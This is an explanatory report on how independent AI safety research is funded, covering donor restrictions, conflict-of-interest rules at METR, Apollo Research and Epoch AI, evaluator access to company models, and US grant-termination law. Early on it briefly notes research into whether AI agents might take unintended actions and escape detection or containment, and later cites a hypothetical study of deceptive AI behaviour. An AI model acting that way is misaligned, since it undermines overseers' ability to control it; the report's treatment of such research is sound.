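# Funding independent AI safety research without government or political money: what donor restrictions gain and cost

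## Who funds independent AI safety research, and what is a donor restriction?

Independent AI safety research is the study of the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and of ways to reduce them, by people outside the companies that build the leading systems. Many of these people work in nonprofits or universities that have little to sell, so grants and donations cover their salaries and computing bills. Some donors limit who may receive their money or what it may pay for, and some research groups refuse certain kinds of money. In the broad sense, both kinds of limit are donor restrictions.

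Much of the research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research without human help. It also studies whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

Other researchers work on the theory of alignment, which is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They look for mathematical reasons to believe that a way of training or supervising a model will work, including on systems more capable than any they can test. Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does this work, said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it plans to reach higher confidence in alignment or find the obstacles that make it hard.

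The obvious customer for a safety test is the company that built the model, but a tester who depends on that company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Theoretical research has no obvious customer. Groups doing either kind of work also compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but cannot match the equity that the leading companies offer. It must also buy computing power to run small and medium-sized experiments and the AI models that help with its reasoning.

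OpenAI has argued for research by outside teams, saying they can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap" (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

### Where the money comes from

AI companies, governments and private donors all pay for this research, in very unequal amounts.

The companies' direct gifts are small. In February 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a grant to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also set up a joint fund with several philanthropies in October 2023. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund totals a little over $10 million, and the remaining money is reserved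 for narrowly scoped projects. The companies' spending on their own safety teams does not count here, since that research is not independent.

Britain is the largest known government funder. DSIT, its science and technology ministry, budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. According to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, the equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year. The British institute makes grants but also tests models with its own staff, so outside researchers receive only part of its budget.

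Private donors give the most. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reported that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

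| Source of money | Example | Amount and date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI, to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million, February 2026 | A one-off grant |
| Governments | DSIT, for the AI Security Institute | £66 million, 2025/26 | A yearly budget, including the institute's own testing |
| Private donors | Coefficient Giving, to AI safety | $351 million, 2025 | All the grants it committed in one year |

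OpenAI's gift equals about 2% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The comparison is rough because a year's commitments can include grants that recipients will spend over two or three years, while a ministry's budget covers a single year.

Coefficient Giving also gives far more than the other private donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates its 2025 giving at $400 million, based on a slightly different set of grants. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, is next at $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at $30 million. Many of these figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving evidently accounts for well over half of the private total.

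The line between company money and private money is blurry. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over a year for health research, jobs and children's mental health as well as the dangers of AI, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation is legally a charity, but Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classes it with the AI developers in *Independence and Transparency Policy*, reasoning that substantially the same people govern the foundation and OpenAI.

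Many groups draw on several of these sources at once. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, obtained over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University
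- the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund

With this money, FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, support at least 20 fellows a year and start a technical governance team. It said it wanted many funders so that it could offer staff long-term positions, stay independent while working with AI companies and government agencies, and survive changes in the funding climate.

That reasoning is sound, but the five sources of money overlap. Schmidt Sciences gives to FAR.AI directly and has also backed the AI Safety Fund, as has Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI's announcement does not say how much each supporter gave, and a group that gets most of its income from one donor and a little from four others is hardly more secure than a group with a single donor. Resolution says that Coefficient Giving is its only funder to start with, and that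 it hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources later.

### How the field got its funders

Private donors were the first to fund AI safety research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from powerful technologies, ran one of the first grant programmes in the field, and Elon Musk paid for most of it. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million that August, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

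Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for highly effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In its early years, the line between a safety nonprofit and an AI company was not yet clear. In 2017 the couple gave $30 million through their foundation to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory (Forbes India, *Change agents*). Over the following years, Open Philanthropy became the field's main funder. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, about twice as much as in 2024.

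In November 2023, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), and the United States followed with its own. Researchers who had been funded only by philanthropists and the occasional company grant could now apply to a state body, so whether to take government money became a practical question.

In 2026 the AI companies' success began to produce a new class of donor. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, having pledged 5% of them to charity. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Before the listing, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on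 the AI IPOs* that this was a modelled figure that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. No one yet knows how much of the money will go to safety research.

### Three kinds of rule

A source rule is a research group's rule about whose money it will accept. METR, for example, turns down gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. Other rules concern the conditions attached to the money. Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control over its work or bar it from an area of scientific inquiry.

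A recipient rule limits which kinds of organisation a donor will fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, concentrates on grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects, which leaves out most large institutes. This is closer to a speciality than a ban. A much stricter rule would be to decline every group that takes government money, or every group with a lobbying arm.

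A use rule is a donor's rule about what its money may pay for. It can specify the permitted purpose. For example, *Stanford University AI alignment research Barrett and Viteri* records a $153,820 grant from Open Philanthropy to Stanford University for alignment research by one professor and one student. A use rule can also forbid a purpose, usually lobbying, which means trying to influence specific legislation. American law lets charities do a limited amount of lobbying but forbids electioneering, which means supporting or opposing candidates for office, whatever their donors think.

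People often confuse recipient rules with use rules, but the difference matters to applicants. For example, an institute with ten researchers and one lobbyist could accept a grant with a use rule against lobbying, spend it on the researchers and pay the lobbyist from other income. If the funder instead had a recipient rule against groups that lobby, the institute would have to dismiss the lobbyist or forgo the grant.

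The phrase "no government money" can describe three policies. A research group may refuse government funds. A donor may refuse to fund any group that accepts them. Or a donor may fund such groups but refuse to pool its money with the government's.

A group that refuses government money changes only its own income, but a donor who refuses to fund groups with government money can affect many groups, including several of the best known. METR counts the AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI, lists the British science ministry among its funders and clients in *Support us*, along with Google. Both would lose such a donor, even if only a small share of their income came from government.

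Refusing to pool money with other funders has the narrowest effect. The Alignment Project, for example, combines money from British and Australian public bodies, AI companies and private philanthropies in one £27 million fund, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A donor who objected to that arrangement could stay out of the fund and still give directly to any of the 60 or so research projects it supports.

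A group without government money has not necessarily refused it. FAR.AI names no government among its principal supporters, but it plans to work with government AI safety institutes and may just not have received a government grant. A donor who checks only a group's current funders, and not its funding policy, could find that those funders have changed the following year.

### How long grants last and what they allow

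Most of this money comes in grant cycles. A group writes a proposal, the funder investigates and decides, and the money covers a set period, often one to three years. The group applies again before the money runs out. Sampura Research, which two former Google researchers founded to study how humans can help oversee AI, has 18 months of support from Coefficient Giving, according to NDTV Profit. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

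The wait for a decision varies as much as the length of the grant. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. A group on an 18-month grant may therefore have to start looking for its next grant before the first year ends.

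An unrestricted grant, which funders often call general support, is money that the recipient may spend on any part of its charitable work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million in general support over two years for the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory, in November 2022. The centre could use that money to hire an accountant or to replace one line of research with another, whereas Stanford could not do so with a grant for two named people's work.

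In a conditional grant, the donor promises money but pays it only if stated conditions are met. Resolution's $160 million consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. If it hires slowly, it may not receive all of the $52 million. A conditional grant can also carry a use rule, which governs what the recipient may do with the money after it is paid.

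Rules about government and political money affect independence, accountability, durability and the choice of research. Independence suffers when a funder has an interest in the findings, or when outsiders reasonably suspect a conflict of interest (a tie, usually financial, that could bias someone's judgement or appear to). But refusing one funder can increase reliance on the others, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, already objects that many supposedly independent evaluators draw on the same philanthropic network and share board members and former staff. Accountability differs because a ministry must answer to a legislature for what its money achieved, whereas a private donor answers mostly to itself. Durability is whether support outlasts an election, a fall in share prices or a donor's change of mind. The choice of research depends on which funders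 remain, because donors' priorities differ widely. Tallinn's include speed limits and off-switches for AI, Macroscopic's include the welfare of AI systems, and Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academics.

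## Which funders and research groups refuse which money?

Most of the written funding rules in AI safety concern money from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the nonprofit cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, charges AI companies for its work but refuses their grants and investments. Epoch AI's *Funders* excludes no class of funder and lists the group's larger contracts with companies and governments. None of these three policies contains a rule against government money.

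| Group | What it refuses | What it still accepts | Reason it gives | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, earlier rule (Barnes) | Gifts from senior decision-makers at AI companies; half or more of its funding from company staff | Gifts from other company staff, within that limit | Independence and trustworthiness | Probably 2025 |
| METR, current rule (METR) | All gifts made or directed by staff of the leading AI companies; payment for risk assessments | Foundation, individual and government money; free use of companies' models | Freedom to pursue the most promising research, and accuracy | By autumn 2026 |
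| Apollo Research | Pay that depends on the result; grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Fees at market value from those same organisations | Evaluators should receive fair pay, as in larger industries | November 2025 |
| Epoch AI | No class of funder | Donations; contracts with companies and governments | Its clients make important decisions about AI | Late 2026 |

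### METR and the AI companies

In a fundraising post that probably dates from 2025, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives from which METR was "definitely not immune". By autumn 2026, METR had ruled out all such gifts.

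In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, a profile of the group by the Argentine news site El Destape. The old limit was loose enough that up to about $35 million of that could have come from people whose employers' models METR assesses.

The stricter rule costs METR donations, and the loss will probably grow. KSL.com's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company's stock market listing will make many of its employees millionaires, although many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. METR has given up donations from ordinary engineers and researchers, some of whom know its work well and might have been generous. The co-founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the listing price, matters less here,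 because the old rule would presumably have excluded the co-founders as senior decision-makers. The $71 million suggests that METR can afford the loss for now, but no one knows how much the employees would have given.

The phrase "at the direction of" matters because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity; the donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction immediately and later advises the charity where to send the money. Legally, the charity makes the final gift, so a rule that covered only gifts "by" employees might not cover it. Such gifts are common in AI safety. Epoch AI, for example, lists three, from Jaan Tallinn, Likith Govindaiah and Carl Shulman, totaling $1.1 million.

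Money earned from AI companies still seems able to reach METR in other ways. METR accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and the German charity Effektiv Spenden. If an Anthropic employee pays into a pool and its managers choose METR, the employee has not directed the gift. The rule's wording also doesn't cover former employees who still own shares, or outside investors in the companies. METR recommends that most donors give through every.org, a website that passes gifts on in batches. That could make it harder to check where each donor works, so the rule may depend partly on donors' honesty.

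METR is also less strict about governments. It partners with the British AI Security Institute, which also supports it, and its contract with the European AI Office pays for technical help with assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. METR probably treats governments differently because it judges companies, while governments are among the users of its findings. The distinction is imperfect because the British institute also tests models, and METR may one day want to criticise its methods.

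METR's largest remaining tie to the companies is free use of their models. Companies measure this use in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. METR says it receives "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, but it does not count these as funding. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied access and tokens for this work, but states that METR takes no compensation for risk assessments.

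Free access to models saves METR money, but it also determines what METR can study. Of the 22 risk assessments METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, it carried out 19 in partnership with a company. The other three covered models that anyone can download and run, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Companies give METR no grants that they could cancel, but a company that disliked its findings could withhold its next model.

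This dependence deepened in October 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing what they conceal.

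Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's funding rule helps METR meet the financial requirement. Operational independence is harder to judge when evaluators work in the company's offices and on its machines.

Access can also come with conditions that a funding rule would not cover. Anthropic has placed SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in a lower tier of access than METR, and evaluators in that tier need the company's approval to publish. Transluce's rule against editorial control would bar a donor from demanding the same power over a research group's findings, but a policy that deals only with money would allow SecureBio's terms because they apply to information. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI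 sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Personal ties are a further problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The pseudonymous critic Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

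Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. He wrote this a month before the October terms, which partly address his concerns because they include no veto. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a more serious problem, and METR could not remove that power by becoming stricter about donations.

### Taking company money on stated terms

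Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view of payment. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should grow into an established industry. Apollo describes this as an arrangement for now, until the field reaches a point where other mechanisms may be promising.

Apollo's safeguards govern how it takes money. It rejects any job where the pay depends on the outcome, so a company cannot promise a bonus for a clean result. It turns down grants and investments outside its contracts, which a company could use to build goodwill between evaluations. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

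Charging for evaluations lets Apollo grow as demand for testing grows, without waiting for a philanthropist, and a contract makes clear what the client has bought. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable report on the current model, but an evaluator with few possible clients still has to worry that a harsh report will lose it future contracts. METR doesn't have that financial worry, but as long as it needs access to the models, a harsh report could lose it that access.

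Epoch AI is even more permissive. Its listed clients and collaborators include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as the European AI Office, the British science ministry and the investment firm Bridgewater. The list also includes METR, for a software engineering benchmark that Epoch helped build in 2025.

Epoch decides case by case. It considers whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, and whether Epoch will learn something from the project, can publish the results, and will keep full control over what it publishes. It prefers public work but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors' money does not subsidise a company's research. It promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data.

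The last promise matters because Epoch studies some of its own clients. It developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI systems, in partnership with OpenAI, whose models are among those Epoch ranks. If OpenAI could see problems that its competitors could not, its scores would mean less. Disclosing that access would let readers take it into account when interpreting the scores, but would not remove the conflict of interest.

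Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise and give it more to spend when its work is most needed. This makes sense as a financial hedge, but it gives Epoch a small stake in the success of an industry it measures. An evaluator that held shares in a company it was assessing would fail Anthropic's test. Epoch's funders page does not name the shares, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often this conflict of interest arises.

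Epoch is willing to take money from almost anyone, but it depends heavily on one donor. It lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million of that, or roughly 96%. Counting contract income and small donations would lower the share, though Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

Epoch limits its own political activity, but it still accepts money from governments and from companies that lobby. It does not lobby or recommend policies, although it will explain what a policy would do. If a law applied to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, for example, Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would cover, but it would not say whether the law was a good idea. It might add that the threshold would have to rise over time to keep the number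 of developers small.

### Which money each group regards as a threat

The groups' policies differ partly because their work differs. METR and Apollo judge particular companies' models, so they worry most about money from those companies, though they disagree about whether charging a fee is more dangerous than depending on donors. Epoch mainly supplies data to decision-makers, and it seems to worry more about losing editorial control or having a hidden sponsor than about who the client is.

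The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of large technology companies, refuses corporate money. This suits its work, because it criticizes the whole industry and almost any technology company could become its subject. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, has presented its nonprofit status as protection from both market and government pressure. Unlike the other groups, it names government as a source of pressure. But a group can pursue that aim of protection by drawing on many funders as well as by refusing some of them.

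Even groups that take no money from AI companies may rely on people whose wealth depends on those companies. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, claims in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the sole funders of AI safety organisations, and that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing future grants or jobs.

The claim about funding is hard to reconcile with the figures for 2025, when Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the private money, most of it from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The claim could become more accurate as Anthropic's founders and employees begin to give away their shares. The fear of losing jobs does not depend on who funds the field today, and METR's ban on employee gifts does not address it. The evidence that researchers censor themselves is thin. The newsletter notes that safety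 groups have criticised Anthropic little, but also that many of them consider it the most responsible developer. People who believe that would criticise Anthropic less even without pressure from donors.

The more obvious gap in the existing rules concerns donors who own shares in AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

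Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical family to show how such ties can combine. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's investment. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity equal to what he gave up.

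The example is exaggerated, but the father's position is realistic. An early investor may have far more to lose from a damaging safety report than an ordinary employee, and a ban on employee gifts does not apply to him. Asking major donors to declare their holdings would at least let readers of an evaluation see the financial connection. Refusing money from everyone who owns AI shares would be much harder, since most large foundations hold broad portfolios that include the big technology companies.

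### Is there a donor that excludes both government and political money?

No AI safety funder appears to have published a rule that excludes both groups with government money and groups involved in politics. Private donors can set such terms without announcing them, so one may well exist. The new fortunes from Anthropic's listing have produced at least one partial example, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which bars the use of its money for lobbying and political donations. The rule covers only how the fund's own money is spent, so groups that lobby with other money or hold government contracts could still qualify.

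A donor's past grants are poor evidence of a rule about where grantees get their other money. A donor that has funded only groups without government income may have chosen them for their research alone.

A donor who wanted to exclude both kinds of money would have to define exactly what the ban covers, as METR has had to do in its rule on company staff. The European AI Office pays METR under a contract for services, so a ban on groups that accept government "grants" would miss that income. A ban on all government "support" might also cover free computing time or access to a state laboratory. The donor would then need to decide whether to count public money that reaches a group through a pooled fund such as the Alignment Project, which is partly funded by a government.

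## What does government money bring with it, and does it change what researchers say?

Governments support outside researchers with grants, contracts and help in kind. A grant pays for work that serves a public purpose, usually following a plan the researcher proposed. A contract buys something for the government's own use, as when the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. Help in kind might be computing time, advice from government scientists or access to a state laboratory. American law also has the cooperative agreement, a grant under which the agency's staff take a substantial part in the work.

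The risk to independence depends on the arrangement. Under a contract, the government picks the question and may withhold the results. An institute that advises a ministry on how terrorists could misuse a model, for example, might never get permission to publish its report, but it would have accepted that condition when it signed. Under a grant, the researcher normally decides what to publish but has to propose something the agency wants to fund. Free computing time can also threaten independence, because a group that plans its experiments around a state supercomputer would struggle without it.

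Most of the recent conflict over political interference concerns grants, and the best-documented cases come from the United States.

### How a grant works, from the call to the renewal

In the United States, Congress creates a grant programme by law and states its purpose, and an agency works out the details and publishes a call for proposals. Political priorities enter openly at this stage, and they should, because voters elect governments partly to decide what public money is for. If a call asks for research on AI-assisted hacking and leaves out the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, researchers who study loss of control can still publish what they like, but they need another funder.

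Experts then review the proposals, and most fail. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues), the government's appeal to the Supreme Court in a case about cancelled grants, cites an estimate that the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds about 10,000 of the 50,000 proposals it receives each year. NSF pays for basic research in most fields outside medicine, and in 2023 it started a programme on safe AI systems with help from Open Philanthropy. When only one proposal in five succeeds, some good ones must fail, so an official could reject a project for political reasons without leaving much evidence.

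In August 2025, *EO 14332-Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Trump, 2025) required the president's senior appointees to approve all discretionary grants and check that each one fits the administration's priorities. Discretionary grants are those that an agency awards by choice rather than by a formula in law.

In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for federal grants, proposed writing this into regulation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), discretionary awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where applicable. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that expert review would be only advisory, a significant change at many agencies. An appointee could then reject the proposal that the experts ranked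 highest.

The Office of Management and Budget (2026) defends the proposal on grounds of accountability, arguing that agencies spent public money between 2021 and 2024 on causes most Americans did not support, without enough oversight to stop them. The general point has some merit, since a panel of academics does not answer to voters. But the president's priorities are a poor test for safety research. A finding that a leading American company's model is dangerous may be very useful to the public without advancing the president's policy.

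After approval, the recipient signs an agreement that sets the budget, the reports due and the grounds on which the agency can end the grant. Under Supreme Court precedent, the government may restrict how the grant is spent but may not use it to control what the recipient says with other money. In a 2013 case about money for foreign aid groups, the Court held that the government could forbid recipients to spend the grant on promoting prostitution, but could not make them adopt a policy against prostitution.

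The agency usually pays in stages while the recipient reports on its progress and spending. The 2025 order directed OMB to stop recipients from drawing money without the agency's express authorisation. This lets officials put pressure on a recipient without ending its grant. A university could probably cover a two-month delay from its reserves, but a safety group of eight people might have to stop paying a member of staff.

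Officials can influence a group most quietly when its grant comes up for renewal. The group has to compete again under whatever priorities then apply. A refusal to renew is much harder to challenge than a cancellation, because the agency has broken no promise.

### Ending a grant early

Federal agencies can end a grant early under a disputed provision, section 200.340 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination* allows the agency to end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms, both sides to agree to end it, or the recipient to withdraw. The agency may also end the grant under the terms of the award itself, including when the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The agency must state all termination provisions clearly and unambiguously in the award.

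OMB introduced the language on priorities in 2020 and revised it slightly in 2024. It became important after January 2025, when a new administration told agencies to review their existing grants and cancel those that conflicted with its policies. In many of the termination letters, agencies gave no reason except that the project no longer matched their priorities.

The wording doesn't specify which priorities count. Suppose an agency funds a three-year study of deceptive behaviour in AI models, and after a year a new director decides that the agency should only study hacking. The director can cancel the study if the clause refers to the agency's current priorities, but has to wait for the grant to run out if it refers to the priorities at the time of the award.

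A federal court in Boston chose the second reading in July 2026. Talwani's *Memorandum & Order* (2026) ruled for 20 states, three governors and the District of Columbia, which reported at least 1,180 active grants worth about $5.4 billion. The National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026) explains that the decision relied on other parts of the regulations, which require agencies to disclose their goals before they make an award; a state cannot knowingly accept a condition written later.

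That reasoning may protect future recipients less than current ones, because a recipient has had notice if the grant said from the start that the agency could cancel it at any time. The August 2025 order calls for revising even existing grants "to permit immediate termination for convenience" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2025), a power the government has long had over its contractors. OMB's proposed rule would let an agency end a grant whenever it judged this to be in its own interest, and would add a similar power to suspend grants.

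Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) reports that a spending law signed in September bars OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December 2026. OMB was still holding consultations in November, so anyone who accepts a federal grant now cannot be sure which termination rules will apply next year.

### The National Science Foundation cuts and the courts

In 2025 NSF ended about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, out of a budget of $9 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* notes that the agency told recipients their projects no longer served its goals or priorities, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

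The administration's main target was work on diversity, equity and inclusion. OMB cites a 2024 Senate committee report that put 27% of NSF's new grants that year in this category or "other far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. It is hard to believe that what scientists were studying changed that much in three years. Some of the ninetyfold increase probably reflects how they described their work, because applicants use the language they think a funder wants.

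Researchers can lose government money for following the government's own earlier requirements. CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) describes a $36 million dementia grant, led by a professor at the University of California, Davis, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled in 2025 for its focus on diversity. The first Trump administration had required applicants to include that focus. NIH restored the grant shortly after CalMatters reported the story.

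Agencies found many of the grants they cut by searching applications for particular words. Lawyers for the researchers say this is why NSF cancelled a project on leaf diversity and aquatic insects, which had nothing to do with social policy. An AI researcher who wrote about the diversity of a model's training data could lose a grant the same way. The Department of Energy cut grants specifically in states that had voted against Trump in 2024, a criterion even less related to research.

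Recipients have sued, with mixed results. In August 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to recover money, as MS NOW reported in *Divided Supreme Court gives Trump admin emergency relief on NIH grant cuts*. In November 2026 the Court declined to intervene against one group of researchers who had won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump’s plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026).

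| Grants in dispute | What the court decided | Result for recipients |
|---|---|---|
| NIH research grants; Supreme Court, August 2025 (MS NOW) | Challenges to cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government | The lower court's order reversing the cancellations no longer applied |
| NSF grants; federal court in Washington, September 2025 and March 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Bloomberg Law) | The judge refused an early order against NSF, but later let part of the case go ahead | The case continues without an order restoring the money |
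| University of California grants; federal appeals court, May 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | Cancelling grants because of their viewpoint violates the constitutional right to free speech | The researchers keep their restored grants |
| Grants to states; federal court in Boston, July 2026 (Talwani) | Agencies cannot use the termination clause to enforce priorities adopted after the award | The ruling protects existing grants but returns no lost money |

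The California case, *Thakur v. Trump*, depended on how far a government may control speech it pays for. Sauer and colleagues argued that a government may favour some viewpoints when it funds speech, though not when it regulates speech. They relied on a 1998 decision that let the National Endowment for the Arts consider decency when choosing which artists to fund. They also argued that any selective programme has to turn down some ideas, and that the Biden administration had favoured projects on racial equity in the same way.

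The appeals court accepted that a government may choose which programmes to fund. It objected because the agencies had singled out individual researchers within existing programmes for their presumed views. Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts* reports that NIH and NSF confirmed in court papers that they cut grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration".

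The court's distinction makes sense but offers limited protection. An agency that loses in court can leave the same subject out of its next call for proposals. The Supreme Court gave no reasons for refusing the appeal, so its refusal does not bind courts elsewhere. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) notes that a panel of another appeals court lifted an injunction against the same two presidential orders.

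The case covers only University of California researchers, so a safety nonprofit would have to bring its own lawsuit. Researchers whose form letters gave no specific explanation did worse than those who could show that the government disliked their views, because the appeals court thought the form-letter claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. This gives agencies an incentive to explain as little as possible.

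Even so, these researchers had a remedy that people with private grants lack. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that the cancellation letters began arriving in April 2025 and that a judge ordered the money restored in June. The constitutional right to free speech restrains only governments, so it would not help a research group that lost a private foundation's support because the foundation's founder disliked a paper. The group would have to look for protection in the grant agreement.

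### When a safety institute changes its remit

Governments can also change the public bodies that researchers work with. In February 2025 DSIT renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also started a joint team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI.

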